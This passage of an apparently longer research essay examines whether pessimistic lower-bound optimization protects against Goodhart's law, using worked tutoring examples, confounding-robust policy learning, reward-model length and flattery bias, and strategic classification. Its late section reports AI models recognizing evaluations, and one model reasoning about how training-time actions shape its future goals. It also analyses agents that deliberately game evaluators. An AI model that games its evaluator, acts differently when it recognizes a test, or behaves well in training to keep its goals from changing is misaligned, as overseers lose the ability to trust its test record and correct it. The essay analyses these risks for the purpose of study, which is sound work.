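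This filter removes disputed answers from training, whereas a lower bound gives them a low score. It is well suited to errors made by individual judges, because these cause disagreement. The evidence that it improves true quality is weaker, because the model that graded the health benchmark was also one of the judges in the best version, and any bias it had could have raised both the training reward and the final grade. On science questions with known answers, the same method scored 41.2%, against 40.6% for the best single judge, a difference of less than one correct answer on a test of about 100 questions.

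Pessimism has a clearer advantage over averaging when only one evaluator avoids overrating an answer, because the minimum is that evaluator's score, while the mean moves much less. But the minimum falls just as far when the lone dissenter is mistaken, so relying on it means rejecting some good answers because of one evaluator's errors. An error that every evaluator shares still causes no disagreement.

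## Does pessimism help when the proxy is causally mistaken?

Motivated pupils do more practice papers, and they also learn more. Suppose an education department's records show that each extra paper is associated with 2 more points of lasting learning, but this is entirely due to motivation and the papers themselves teach nothing. If the department makes every pupil do ten more papers, it will expect a gain of 20 points per pupil and get none.

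A lower bound barely changes that forecast. If the standard error is 0.05, a bound two standard errors below the estimate is 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 points per paper. Four times as much data would halve the standard error and raise the bound to 1.95, so more records move the bound further from the true effect of zero. At 1.9 points per paper, ten papers have a lower bound of 19 points, so an ordinary pessimistic optimizer would choose them over a tutoring programme with a proven gain of 5 points.

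The same records would still help the department find pupils who had learned a lot. The error appears only when the department sets the number of papers itself.

### Where the chooser intervenes

Manheim and Garrabrant draw three causal diagrams, which differ in what the chooser changes. In the diagrams, X is a third variable that connects the goal with the metric.

| What the chooser sets | Causal links beforehand | Example |
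|---|---|---|
| A shared cause, X | goal ← X → metric | A teacher trains general test-taking skills, which affect the results of two different tests |
| An intermediate variable, X | goal → X → metric | A teacher drills pupils to answer quickly, which normally comes from understanding |
| The metric itself | any | A teacher changes the grades |

The practice papers belong in the last row. Motivation is a shared cause of papers and learning, but the department changes only the papers, which are its metric.

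Intervening on a cause shared by the goal and the metric can improve both. Suppose each equals the shared cause X plus independent noise, where X has variance 16 and each noise term has variance 9. A pupil who is 10 points above average on the metric is then, on average, 6.4 points above average on the goal. If a teacher brings every pupil up to the same high level of X, both averages rise, but a lead on the metric no longer predicts a lead on the goal, so selecting pupils by the metric selects only for noise. A narrow confidence interval around the old figure of 6.4 does not protect against this, because the teacher has removed the relation it was estimated from.

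Causal Goodhart can also occur without any uncertainty, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of windmills that slow the wind. Suppose each of n windmills produces 100 − n units of power. A survey of the empty site correctly finds enough wind for 100 units per windmill, so the uncertainty interval has zero width and the lower bound equals the estimate. A pessimistic builder therefore expects 100n units and fills the site. The actual total is n(100 − n), which peaks at 50 windmills and falls to zero at 100.

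### A worst case over causal models

A defender of pessimism can reply that the builder was uncertain about the wind after construction, and should have included that in the uncertainty set. The same reply works for the practice papers. Write a pupil's learning as

V = (2 − c)P + cM,

where P is the number of papers the pupil does and M is the number the pupil would choose to do. In the records, pupils chose for themselves, so P = M and V = 2P whatever the value of c. Once the department sets P, M stays the same and each extra paper adds only 2 − c points.

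The number c is the part of the association that comes from motivation. The records fit every value of c equally well, so more records of the same kind cannot narrow it down, just as a panel's scores cannot reveal an error that all its judges share. But if the department assumes that c is at most δ, it has a lower bound of

2 − δ − 0.1.

With δ = 1, the bound is 0.9 and the department may still order the papers. Once δ reaches 1.9, the bound is zero and the pessimistic rule rejects the practice. Four times as much data would raise this threshold only to 1.95. Pessimism can deal with a causal mistake if someone includes the right causal models in the set.

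Statisticians have long done this kind of calculation. Partial identification means working out the range of effects that fit both the data and the assumptions. Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation under weaker and weaker assumptions to see when the conclusion changes.

Suppose half of the pupils join a revision club. Of those who join, 80% pass the exam, compared with 50% of the others. If we assume nothing about why pupils joined, the pass rate if everyone joined could be as low as 40%, because all the pupils who stayed away might have failed even with the club's help. If nobody joined, it could be as high as 75%, because all the joiners might have passed anyway. The club's effect could therefore be as low as −35 percentage points, and similar reasoning gives an upper limit of +65. A range calculated this way is always 100 points wide, so it always includes zero.

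Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, consider such bounds too conservative, and limit how strong the confounding can be. Confounding means that an unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. Their limit, Γ, applies to the odds of treatment. Among pupils who look the same in the records, some would pass with the club's help and others would not. The odds that either group joined may differ from the recorded odds by a factor of at most Γ. The same limit applies to pupils who would pass or fail without the club. In this example the results are as follows, leaving out sampling error:

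| Γ | Lowest pass rate if all join | Highest pass rate if none join | Smallest effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 80% | 50% | +30 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 58.3% | +16.7 |
| 2 | 70% | 62.5% | +7.5 |
| 2.5 | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| No limit | 40% | 75% | −35 |

The conclusion that the club helps holds until Γ reaches 2.5. At that value, pupils with a recorded 50% chance of joining could have had a true chance between 29% and 71%, depending on how their exam would turn out.

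### Confounding-robust policies

Kallus and Zhou turn this into a method for choosing a policy, such as a rule for which patients to treat:

1. They estimate from the records how likely each patient was to get the treatment that he or she got.
2. They weight each patient by one divided by that probability, so that patients who got an unusual treatment for their kind count for more.
3. They let an adversary change the weights, within limits that follow from Γ, to make a proposed policy look as bad as possible compared with a baseline such as current care.
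4. They choose the policy that does best under this worst case.

The adversary's problem is easy to compute because, according to *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), it reduces to a one-dimensional search.

Kallus and Zhou prove that if the true weights lie within the limits, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The allowance for confounding does not shrink as n grows.

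The method was tested on hormone replacement therapy, where confounding had already misled doctors. In an observational study, in which women and their doctors chose the treatment, the therapy appeared to reduce coronary heart disease by 40–50%. A parallel randomized trial found that it increased the risk of the disease, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. A common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also had healthier habits, which the records left out.

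Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 records in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome combined blood pressure with a hypothetical bonus for treatment, which represented its other benefits, and they varied the size of the bonus. For moderate bonuses, methods that ignored confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better at moderate values of Γ. When the bonus was so large that nearly everyone should have been treated, the robust method treated too few women and did worse than the methods that ignored confounding.

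### Worst-case value and worst-case improvement

Once the set includes confounding, comparing the options' worst-case values can lead to a different choice than comparing their worst-case improvements over a baseline. In the club example with Γ = 3, the pass rate is at least 60% if everyone joins and at least 33% if nobody does, so comparing worst-case values favors the club. But the pass rate without the club could be as high as 67%, so the club's worst-case improvement is 60 − 67 = −7 points, and comparing improvements favors leaving things as they are. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) notes that the two criteria select the same policy when there is no confounding.

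Comparing improvements protects whatever is already in place. Comparing values has a less obvious bias. If no assumption limits the confounding, the worst-case value of action x is

P(x) × (average outcome when people chose x) + (1 − P(x)) × a,

where P(x) is the share of people who chose x and a is the lowest possible outcome. For the club this gives 40%, against 25% without it. If only a fifth of the pupils had joined, with the same pass rates, the figures would be 16% and 40%, and the rule would reject the club. It favours actions that were common in the past as well as actions that went well.

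*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) extends this bound to sequences of decisions and applies it to twelve Atari games. A skilled program, the demonstrator, played while seeing the whole screen. The learner had to learn to play from records of those games, with part of the screen hidden. In Pong, the demonstrator hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner. Centre shots therefore usually win points in the records, and a learner that cannot see the opponent will overrate them.

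On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Li and colleagues' method averaged 1.04. DQN, a standard learning method, averaged 0.10 when trained on the same records and 0.13 when trained by playing the partly hidden games. Li and colleagues' method beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games, although its only assumption about the confounding is that rewards have known limits.

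This is impressive evidence that a worst case over causal models can be useful, but the set-up suited this approach. The demonstrator was good, so a rule that favours common actions tended to favour good ones. The main comparison includes no learner that simply imitates the demonstrator, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from imitation. Training was also short. Li and colleagues report that DQN practising on its own usually needed three times as many steps to begin improving. They also warn that training on more confounded data may amplify a bias, which is the same lesson the practice papers suggest.

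### Measuring disagreement between causal models

In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) measure how much the confounding could matter instead of assuming a limit. They train several models of the world, each with its own hidden variable, to reproduce the same records. The models then predict the value of a new policy, and the rule subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance of their predictions. They call this variance "delphic" uncertainty. It remains even with unlimited data, because different causal models can fit the records perfectly and still predict different values for a new policy.

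In a simulation of patients with sepsis, the data omitted whether each patient had diabetes. More data reduced ordinary uncertainty but not delphic uncertainty, which was highest for the one treatment whose effect depended on diabetes.

They then used records of more than 33,000 stays in intensive care, and hid up to 14 variables that had influenced the doctors' decisions. They estimated how well each learned policy would do, using the hidden variables for the evaluation:

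| Method | Nothing hidden | All 14 hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the doctors | 65.4 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary pessimism | 68.2 | 59.3 |
| Pessimism over causal models | 67.6 | 62.2 |

Conservative Q-Learning, a standard pessimistic method, did best or nearly best when no variables were hidden. When all 14 were hidden, its score fell by 8.9 points and it did no better than copying the doctors. Penalizing disagreement between causal models reduced the drop to 5.4 points. These are estimates from past records, not results from treating patients.

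As with an ensemble of reward models, the width reflects only the differences between the models the designers trained. Pace and colleagues varied the models' structure and their assumptions about the hidden variable, and found that a limited selection was enough to improve results. But if every model in the selection underestimates the confounding, their predictions will agree too closely.

### Removing the confounding first

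Other researchers use causal assumptions to remove the confounding and apply pessimism only to the remaining errors. Suppose motivation affects pupils' history results but maths practice papers do not. If pupils who do more maths papers also do better in history, motivation is a likely reason. History results are a negative control, a variable that the confounder affects but the action does not.

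A simple subtraction would work only if motivation affected both subjects equally. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (Lu, Min and colleagues, 2022) uses two kinds of control variable to avoid that assumption. In its setting, a decision-maker acts on a hidden state that the records show only indirectly. The method uses earlier and current observations as the controls to calculate a "bridge function", which depends only on recorded variables but has the same average as the policy's true value.

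The bridge exists only if the observations carry enough information about the hidden state. In the simplest case, each hidden state must produce a pattern of observations that no combination of the other states' patterns can reproduce. If that holds, Lu and colleagues build a confidence region for the bridge function and choose the policy with the best worst case within it. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is impossible when a fixed allowance for confounding remains. In their method, the bridge function corrects for the confounders, while pessimism handles sampling error and thin coverage.

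In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) also separate causal analysis from pessimism. They combine records from several sources, none of which is sufficient alone. One source may contain a negative control, while another contains an instrument, which changes the action and affects the outcome only through it. A lottery for free practice papers could be an instrument. They describe pessimism as a "downstream mechanism" that brings statistical uncertainty into the choice after the causal analysis.

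### What δ rests on

All these methods depend on a causal assumption that the original records cannot confirm. Bounds such as δ and Γ assume a limit on how strong an unrecorded factor can be. Kallus and Zhou suggest judging that limit against the recorded variables, by leaving out one at a time and seeing how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, most variables changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, although age and a few others changed them more. On that basis, they found that a policy designed for Γ = 1.14 would remain safe if the true value were as high as 1.2.

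This makes the assumption easier to discuss but does not test it. Someone still has to judge that no missing factor is as important as age. In the tutoring example, the department might compare motivation with family income, which it has on record, and conclude that δ is 0.5. The papers would then have a lower bound of 1.4, and the department would order them.

The department could run an experiment instead of relying on judgement. Suppose it assigns practice papers at random within a small group of pupils and measures the papers' effect with a standard error of 0.5. The estimate will probably be close to zero, with a lower bound near −1, so the department rejects the papers. The estimate is ten times less precise than the one from the records, and could use about a hundredth as many pupils, but it leads to the right choice because pupils' motivation no longer determines how many papers they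 do.

### Is a taste for length a causal error?

Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, an error that can fall under any of three variants of Goodhart's law. Suppose the score is the answer's quality plus a bonus for padding.

In a fixed pool of answers, some have more padding than others for reasons unrelated to quality. The padding bonus then acts like noise, and picking the highest-scoring answer selects partly for quality and partly for padding. This is why Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart in their tests. In both cases, quality rises more slowly than the score but does not have to fall. Unlike random noise, however, the padding bonus does not average out if the same answer is scored again.

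The error is extremal if the reward model extends a real trend to lengths at which extra words no longer help. It should then disappear when all the answers have lengths like those in the reward model's training data. The error is causal if reinforcement learning has taught the language model to pad its answers. By Garrabrant's test, it should then disappear when the reward model is used only to select among finished answers.

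Pessimism that bases its uncertainty width on unfamiliarity may penalize a 3,000-word answer, but it is much less likely to penalize a padded answer of ordinary length.

### Controlled edits and corrected reward models

A more direct test is to change an answer's length while keeping its content the same. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) did this with five reward models, four of them recent and close to the state of the art. Each school mathematics problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a short correct answer (171 words) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or wordy.

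None of the five did. The oldest model scored wordy answers higher, while several newer ones penalized them, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. The developers of the newer models chose their training data to prevent a bias toward length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. A panel of old and new models would disagree about length, so a pessimistic rule might detect a problem that either kind would miss alone.

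Fein and colleagues also corrected the models without retraining them. They averaged each model's internal activity separately over wordy and short answers, took the difference as a "length direction", and removed that component before the model calculated its score. The correction eliminated most of the measured bias but changed accuracy little. In best-of-64 selection, the average size of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general prompts and from 0.076 to 0.007 on mathematics problems. The accuracy of the selected mathematics answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, while accuracy on a general test of reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

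Flattery was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a single direction could not reduce this bias without reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. All five models had the bias to some degree, so a panel of them could agree on a flattering wrong answer.

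Edits can also reveal weaknesses that nobody has named in advance. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) finds the words to which a score is most sensitive and uses a language model to replace them with synonyms, repeating this until the reward model's preference reverses. Another test adds a reassuring sentence to the worse answer and a warning to the better one. The warning is less convincing as a test, because telling readers that a correct answer may be misleading arguably makes the answer worse. To correct the scores, the paper separates the reward model's internal activity into features and suppresses those that the edits activate unusually strongly. It reports far fewer wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and factual accuracy.

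Measurements like these could improve a lower bound. If padding an answer with 300 words raises its score by 0.6, a designer has reason to subtract about that much from similarly padded answers instead of guessing δ. This works only for features that someone has thought to edit or that a search has found.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, study when training can separate good reasons for a preference from bad ones. If designers can name and measure the bad feature, the method looks for everything in an answer that is statistically independent of it and trains the reward model on the result. They prove that this is possible if the feature's effect on the answers is varied enough. But when the feature is length, requiring independence could also remove informativeness, because informative answers tend to be longer.

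If nobody can name the bad feature, Ng and colleagues rely on differences between the people who judge the answers. For this to work, every judge must respond to all the good features, and no bad feature can influence all the judges. The method keeps what the judges have in common, so if they all like long answers, it will keep length too.

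## Does pessimism help against an agent that games the evaluator?

The records on practice papers were unintentionally misleading, but a tutoring company that knows how the education department chooses has a reason to produce misleading results on purpose. Pessimism doesn't remove that reason, because the department picks the programme with the highest lower bound, so companies will try to raise their lower bounds.

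### A coached result

Suppose a provider enrols 1,600 pupils and coaches them for the department's test. Their average measured gain is 18 points, but their lasting gain is only 3. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 20/√1600 = 0.5, and a bound two standard errors below the estimate is 17. Programme A, which does no coaching, gained 10 points in a trial of 400 pupils, so its bound is 8. The department picks the coached programme because its bound is higher. If A's gain is real, pupils learn about 7 points less on average than they would have under A.

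A more suspicious department might deduct 15 points from every programme for possible coaching. The bounds become 2 and −7, so the coached programme still wins. Its bound is now valid, since 2 is below the true gain of 3, and the department might decide to buy no tutoring at all. But deducting the same amount from both programmes cannot change which one ranks higher. That would require deducting at least 9 points more from the coached programme than from the other.

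The department therefore needs evidence about who can coach. If it learns that A's staff never see the test questions, it can deduct 15 points from the other programme alone, and A wins 8 to 2. It could also use a measure that coaching cannot affect, such as a test given a year later and written by people who have no contact with the providers. With 100 pupils from each programme, which is far less data than the original trials had, the standard errors would be 2 and the typical bounds −1 and 6, leading to the right choice.

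### Gambling on luck

Pessimism does discourage one kind of gaming, which is running many small pilots and reporting only the best. Suppose a provider has the same 3-point programme but cannot coach for the test, so it runs 20 pilots with 16 pupils each and reports the best one. Each pilot has a standard error of 5, so the best shows a gain of about 12.3 points on average, more than A's 10. But its lower bound is 2.3, compared with A's 8. To reach a bound of 8, a pilot would have to show a gain of 18 points, three standard errors above the programme's true gain, and the provider would need about 740 pilots on average to get one.

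The provider would need fewer attempts if it ran very small pilots. A pilot with a single pupil has a standard error of 20, so it needs a result of 48, which is only 2.25 standard errors above the true value. That happens about once in 80 attempts. The department could use wider intervals to account for the number of attempts, but only the provider may know that number unless the department requires providers to register every trial before starting it.

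Coaching is different because it raises the average result. Since L = U − w, each extra point of measured gain adds a point to the lower bound, so the pessimistic rule rewards coaching as much as the plain rule does. The pessimistic rule also rewards enrolment, since going from 16 pupils to 1,600 raises the bound by 9 points even if the test measures nothing of value. The lower bound does give providers less reason to gamble on luck and more reason to produce reliable results.

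### Calibration under adaptive search

The guarantee behind pessimism holds only if every option's error lies within its width. Suppose the department checked this against 200 earlier programmes with known long-run results and found that the lower bound was too high for only four of them. The providers of those programmes were not trying to raise their lower bounds, but once the department announces its rule, new providers choose their methods with the rule in mind, so the old success rate no longer applies.

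Afrin and Shihab give an exact version of this condition for panels of reward models. Suppose a search produces answers one at a time and may use all earlier scores when it produces the next. Let zₖ be the error in the panel's average score for answer k. Their bounds hold if, for every k and every number λ,

E[exp(λzₖ) | everything seen before answer k] ≤ exp(λ²v/2).

In words, someone who knew all the earlier answers and scores would still expect the next error to average zero, and would put the chance of a large error within a bound set by a normal distribution with variance v. If the panel has no constant error, the winner among K answers is overrated by at most √(2v log(K/δ)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For v = 1 and δ = 0.05, this limit is 4.5 points after 1,000 answers and 5.8 after a million, so even a very large search does limited harm under this condition.

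Independent draws with well-behaved errors meet the condition, but a search that keeps its best answer and tries variations of it may not. Suppose all the answers are equally good, and each variation inherits its parent's error plus a random step with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the search keeps the highest-scoring of 100 variations in each round, the error of the answer it keeps grows by about 2.5 points a round. After ten rounds the error is about 25 points, although the search has scored only 1,000 answers. Once a parent has won, we can predict that its variations will be overrated too.

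This search finds an error by chance and then builds on it without modeling why the score went up. An agent that models the evaluator can look for errors deliberately. If it works out that the evaluator overrates some feature by 4 points, it can put that feature into its first answer, but with K = 1 the formula above allows an error of only 2.4 points.

A blind search and an agent that games the evaluator call for different defences. A designer can count a blind search's attempts and stop it early, but this does little against an agent that needs only one attempt. New human judgements of the latest answers can correct the evaluator's errors that a blind search has found, but an agent that understands the evaluator can look for another error.

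Reinforcement learning has something in common with both. The training process has no intentions, but it strengthens whatever behavior raised the score, so errors can accumulate as they did over the ten rounds of variations. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover training in which the language model and its evaluator keep changing together, because the condition can fail there.

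### The worst case over an agent's best responses

Defenders of pessimism can reply that the department left the provider out of its calculation. It could work out how a self-interested provider would respond to each possible rule, then choose the rule that works best given that response.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) studies this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury moves first and publishes a rule for accepting people based on their recorded features. The Contestant then changes those features if acceptance is worth more than the cost of the change. The Jury wants to accept the people who deserve it and reject those who don't. The "strategic maximum" is the highest accuracy it can achieve, given the Contestant's best response.

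For example, suppose applicants' honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with at least 50 deserve acceptance. Each point added by coaching costs a twentieth of what acceptance is worth, so nobody adds more than 20 points. If the Jury accepts scores of 50 and above, everyone between 30 and 50 gets coaching, and the Jury wrongly accepts 20% of all applicants. If it raises the cutoff to 70, everyone who deserves acceptance can reach it by adding at most 20 points and nobody else can, so the Jury makes no mistakes. Raising the cutoff has the same effect as keeping it at 50 and taking the worst case over best responses, which means deducting from every score the 20 points that an applicant could have added.

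It works because everyone can game the score by the same amount. Suppose instead that half of the applicants can add 40 points and the other half can add none. With a cutoff of 70, the Jury accepts undeserving applicants from the first group with honest scores between 30 and 50, and rejects deserving ones from the second group with scores between 50 and 70. Again it is wrong about 20% of applicants, and every other cutoff between 50 and 90 gives the same error rate. If the Jury could tell the groups apart, it could avoid all these mistakes by using a cutoff of 90 for the first group and 50 for the second.

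By the same reasoning, the department makes a different deduction for each provider. If the contract is worth £300,000 and coaching costs the first provider £20,000 for each extra point, that provider would never pay for more than 15 points. If programme A's staff have no access to the test and it would therefore have to spend £150,000 a point, its limit is 2 points. The bounds are then 17 − 15 = 2 for the first provider and 8 − 2 = 6 for A, so the department picks A. A contract worth twice as much would double both deductions, so an allowance large enough for a cheap pilot may be too small for a national contract.

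So the evaluator has to know how hard gaming is and who can do it more easily, which Hardt and colleagues describe with a cost function. They show that for a natural class of cost functions, the Jury can use examples of people who do and do not deserve acceptance to learn a rule that comes arbitrarily close to the strategic maximum, but it must know the cost function beforehand. For cost functions in general, even approximating the strategic maximum is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

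Another difficulty is that some applicants may have raised their scores from 50 to 70 by studying. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) argue that the difference between gaming and improvement is causal, since a change is an improvement only if it raises the quality the evaluator cares about. They prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. The evaluator then faces the same difficulty as with the practice papers, and a deduction that treats every extra point as coaching would penalize providers who teach well.

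### When a score deserves less weight

Instead of deducting points, the department can make its decisions depend less on the score. Suppose it funds programmes in proportion to their estimated gains, and its estimate rises by b points for each measured point. Coaching that adds m points costs a provider m²/2g, where g is its talent for coaching, and brings in funding worth bm. The provider therefore coaches until m = bg, and the measured gain, leaving out sampling error, is

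U = V + bg.

The more weight the department puts on the score, the more coaching contaminates it. If talent for coaching is unrelated to true gains, and the department subtracts the average effect of coaching from its estimates, their mean squared error is

(1 − b)² Var(V) + b⁴ Var(g).

The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences between programmes, and the second is the cost of rewarding some providers' greater talent for coaching. With standard deviations of 4 for true gains and 8 for talent, the results are as follows:

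| How the department sets the weight | Weight, b | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the score at face value, less the average coaching | 1 | 64 |
| Ignores the score | 0 | 16 |
| Fits the weight to the data that this weight produces | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| Announces the best weight in advance and keeps to it | 0.42 | 7.4 |

At full weight, coaching contaminates the score so much that the department would do better to ignore it. Full weight would be right if every provider had the same talent, because Var(g) would then be zero and the standard deduction would remove all the coaching. The damage comes from differences between providers, as it did with the two groups of applicants. A pessimistic rule with equal widths still gives the score full weight (b = 1), so it does not reduce this damage.

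The best weight to announce is lower than the weight that best fits the resulting data. If the department announces 0.42, providers coach only a little, so the score is reliable enough that the best-fitting weight is 0.59. If providers expect the department to switch to that higher weight once the results are in, they will coach more. Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, make the general case for committing in advance to use manipulable data less than would seem best afterwards.

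Refitting the weight every year is a poor substitute for this commitment. After a year at full weight, the scores are so unreliable that the best-fitting weight is 0.2. Providers then have little reason to coach, so the next year's scores look very reliable and the weight rises to 0.86. Coaching returns and the weight falls to 0.25. The swings shrink only slowly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as one case of a wider problem, in which publishing a prediction changes the data it is meant to predict. In that literature, a rule is "stable" if it is the best fit to the data it produces. The weight of 0.50 is stable here, but it is not the best weight.

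The department needs only a rough idea of how much the providers' talents differ. If the true standard deviation is 8 but the department thinks it is 4, it announces a weight of 0.59 and has an error of 10.4. If it thinks the standard deviation is 16, it announces 0.28 and has an error of 8.7. Both errors are much smaller than those from taking the score at face value or ignoring it. This is probably the strongest practical argument for the game-theoretic approach, although the model assumes that the department knows how costs rise with the amount of coaching.

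Coaching inflates the estimate by b²g, so halving the weight b cuts the inflation by three-quarters. Ridge regression, a standard method for preventing overfitting, also penalizes the squares of the weights. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study the connection between ridge regression and manipulation for a forecaster who learns from clean data and then faces people who can manipulate their data at a known cost.

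A lower weight has no effect if one winner gets the whole contract, because multiplying every estimate by 0.42 leaves the same programme in first place and the prize just as large. The department would have to spread the funding more evenly or shift some of the weight to another measure that is harder to coach for.

### Random and secret rules

*Strategic Classification* assumes that the Jury either accepts or rejects each applicant with certainty. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) also allows the Jury to publish a probability of acceptance for each score. For the earlier applicants, each extra point costs a twentieth of what acceptance is worth. If the probability rises steadily from zero at a score of 40 to one at 60, an extra point raises the chance of acceptance by at most a twentieth, so the expected benefit of coaching never exceeds its cost. The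 Jury makes the wrong decision about 5% of applicants, all with scores near 50.

The fixed cutoff of 70 made no mistakes, but it forced deserving applicants with scores between 50 and 70 to pay for coaching, which on average cost half of what acceptance was worth to them. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* counts the effort that qualified people spend against the rule. Whether a few random mistakes are better than this waste depends on what the evaluator cares about.

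The evaluator could also keep the rule secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops the usual assumption that people know the rule exactly, and lets them estimate it from data, for example by looking at earlier applicants. Secrecy can help an evaluator who has made no allowance for gaming. If the Jury accepts scores of 50 and above but applicants can't guess the cutoff, they don't know how much coaching to buy, and a Jury that would have misjudged about 20% of them may misjudge almost none.

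Secrecy can also do harm when the rule already accounts for gaming. Suppose the Jury sets its cutoff at 70 because it expects deserving applicants to raise their scores, but keeps the cutoff secret, and applicants guess that it is 50. Those with honest scores between 50 and 70 see no reason to raise them, and the Jury rejects them all. It is wrong about 20% of applicants, and publishing the rule would have avoided every mistake. A pessimistic deduction for coaching can therefore lead the Jury to reject deserving applicants who had no coaching.

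Every decision also reveals something about the rule, so the rule becomes less secret the more it is used. Garrabrant suggested secret metrics for ordinary opponents but doubted that they would work against a superintelligent one. Such an agent would need few examples to learn a rule, and it might guess most of it by understanding what the evaluator wants.

Garrabrant's only other suggestion was almost the opposite of pessimism. The evaluator could choose a proxy so simple, and optimize it so hard, that an adversary has no room to add anything of its own. If the proxy is the speed of reaching Mars, a plan with a hidden extra purpose should lose to the same plan without it, because pursuing that purpose takes time. He did not think this was a good plan. Optimizing that hard risks extremal Goodhart, and the fastest route to Mars would probably kill the passengers. But caution about unfamiliar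 options leaves many acceptable options with similar scores, and an adversary can then choose which of them the evaluator gets.

### Can AI systems recognize an evaluation?

The 2022 reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues did not test deliberate gaming. They judged that their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas for the rise and fall of the true score might fail for models that could. One of their results fits that judgement. When they optimized two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same reward model, the gap between the proxy score and the true score was almost the same for both, and the true score peaked after almost the same amount of optimization. If the models had been exploiting the reward model on purpose, the larger one would probably have done it better, although two sizes are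 not much evidence.

Models in 2026 are far more aware of their circumstances. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one AISI test.

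A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the answer. A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes a more specific figure from Anthropic's report on the model. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

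*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what gaming would predict. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, improving them if the stated purpose was correct and worsening them if it was wrong. A lower bound from these tests would have been too low, which is the safe direction. But these results show that a model's score can depend on the purpose it is given for the test, and an interval width based on the scatter between runs does not account for this dependence.

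Some models also reason about their own training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might influence later versions of itself, though they had not tried to elicit this reasoning. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. They warn that a model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well in training to keep training from changing those goals.

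A lower bound on safety depends on how many of the tests are informative. Suppose a system passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving. If the tests are a random sample of the situations it will meet, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than 0.3% of them. If it recognizes 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 are evidence about how it behaves in real use, and the limit rises to about 3%. If it recognizes every test, we can't set any limit from its record, however many tests it passes.

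## Would pessimism over whole models of the world cover the other variants?

A defender of pessimism can answer that its failures so far came from uncertainty sets that were too narrow. The chooser could build the set from whole hypotheses about the world, including some in which the proxy is causally mistaken or an agent is gaming it. Existing methods already do this for one error at a time, by limiting hidden confounding or by modeling a provider's best response. If one of the hypotheses in the set is true, the worst-case guarantee holds whichever variant of Goodhart's law is at work.

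### Choosing by the worst hypothesis

Suppose the education department can buy programme A, the coached programme, or nothing. Each cell of the table gives the lasting gain per pupil, in points, if the hypothesis is true.

| Hypothesis | Programme A | Coached programme | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score reflects learning | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| The score reflects coaching | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| *Worst case of these two* | 8 | 3 | 0 |
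| Tutoring displaces lessons | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| *Worst case of all three* | −2 | −5 | 0 |

With the first two hypotheses, the department picks A, which is worth at least 8 points under either. The department avoids the coached programme without finding out whether anyone coached. This works because the coached programme loses 15 points under the coaching hypothesis, while A loses only 2.

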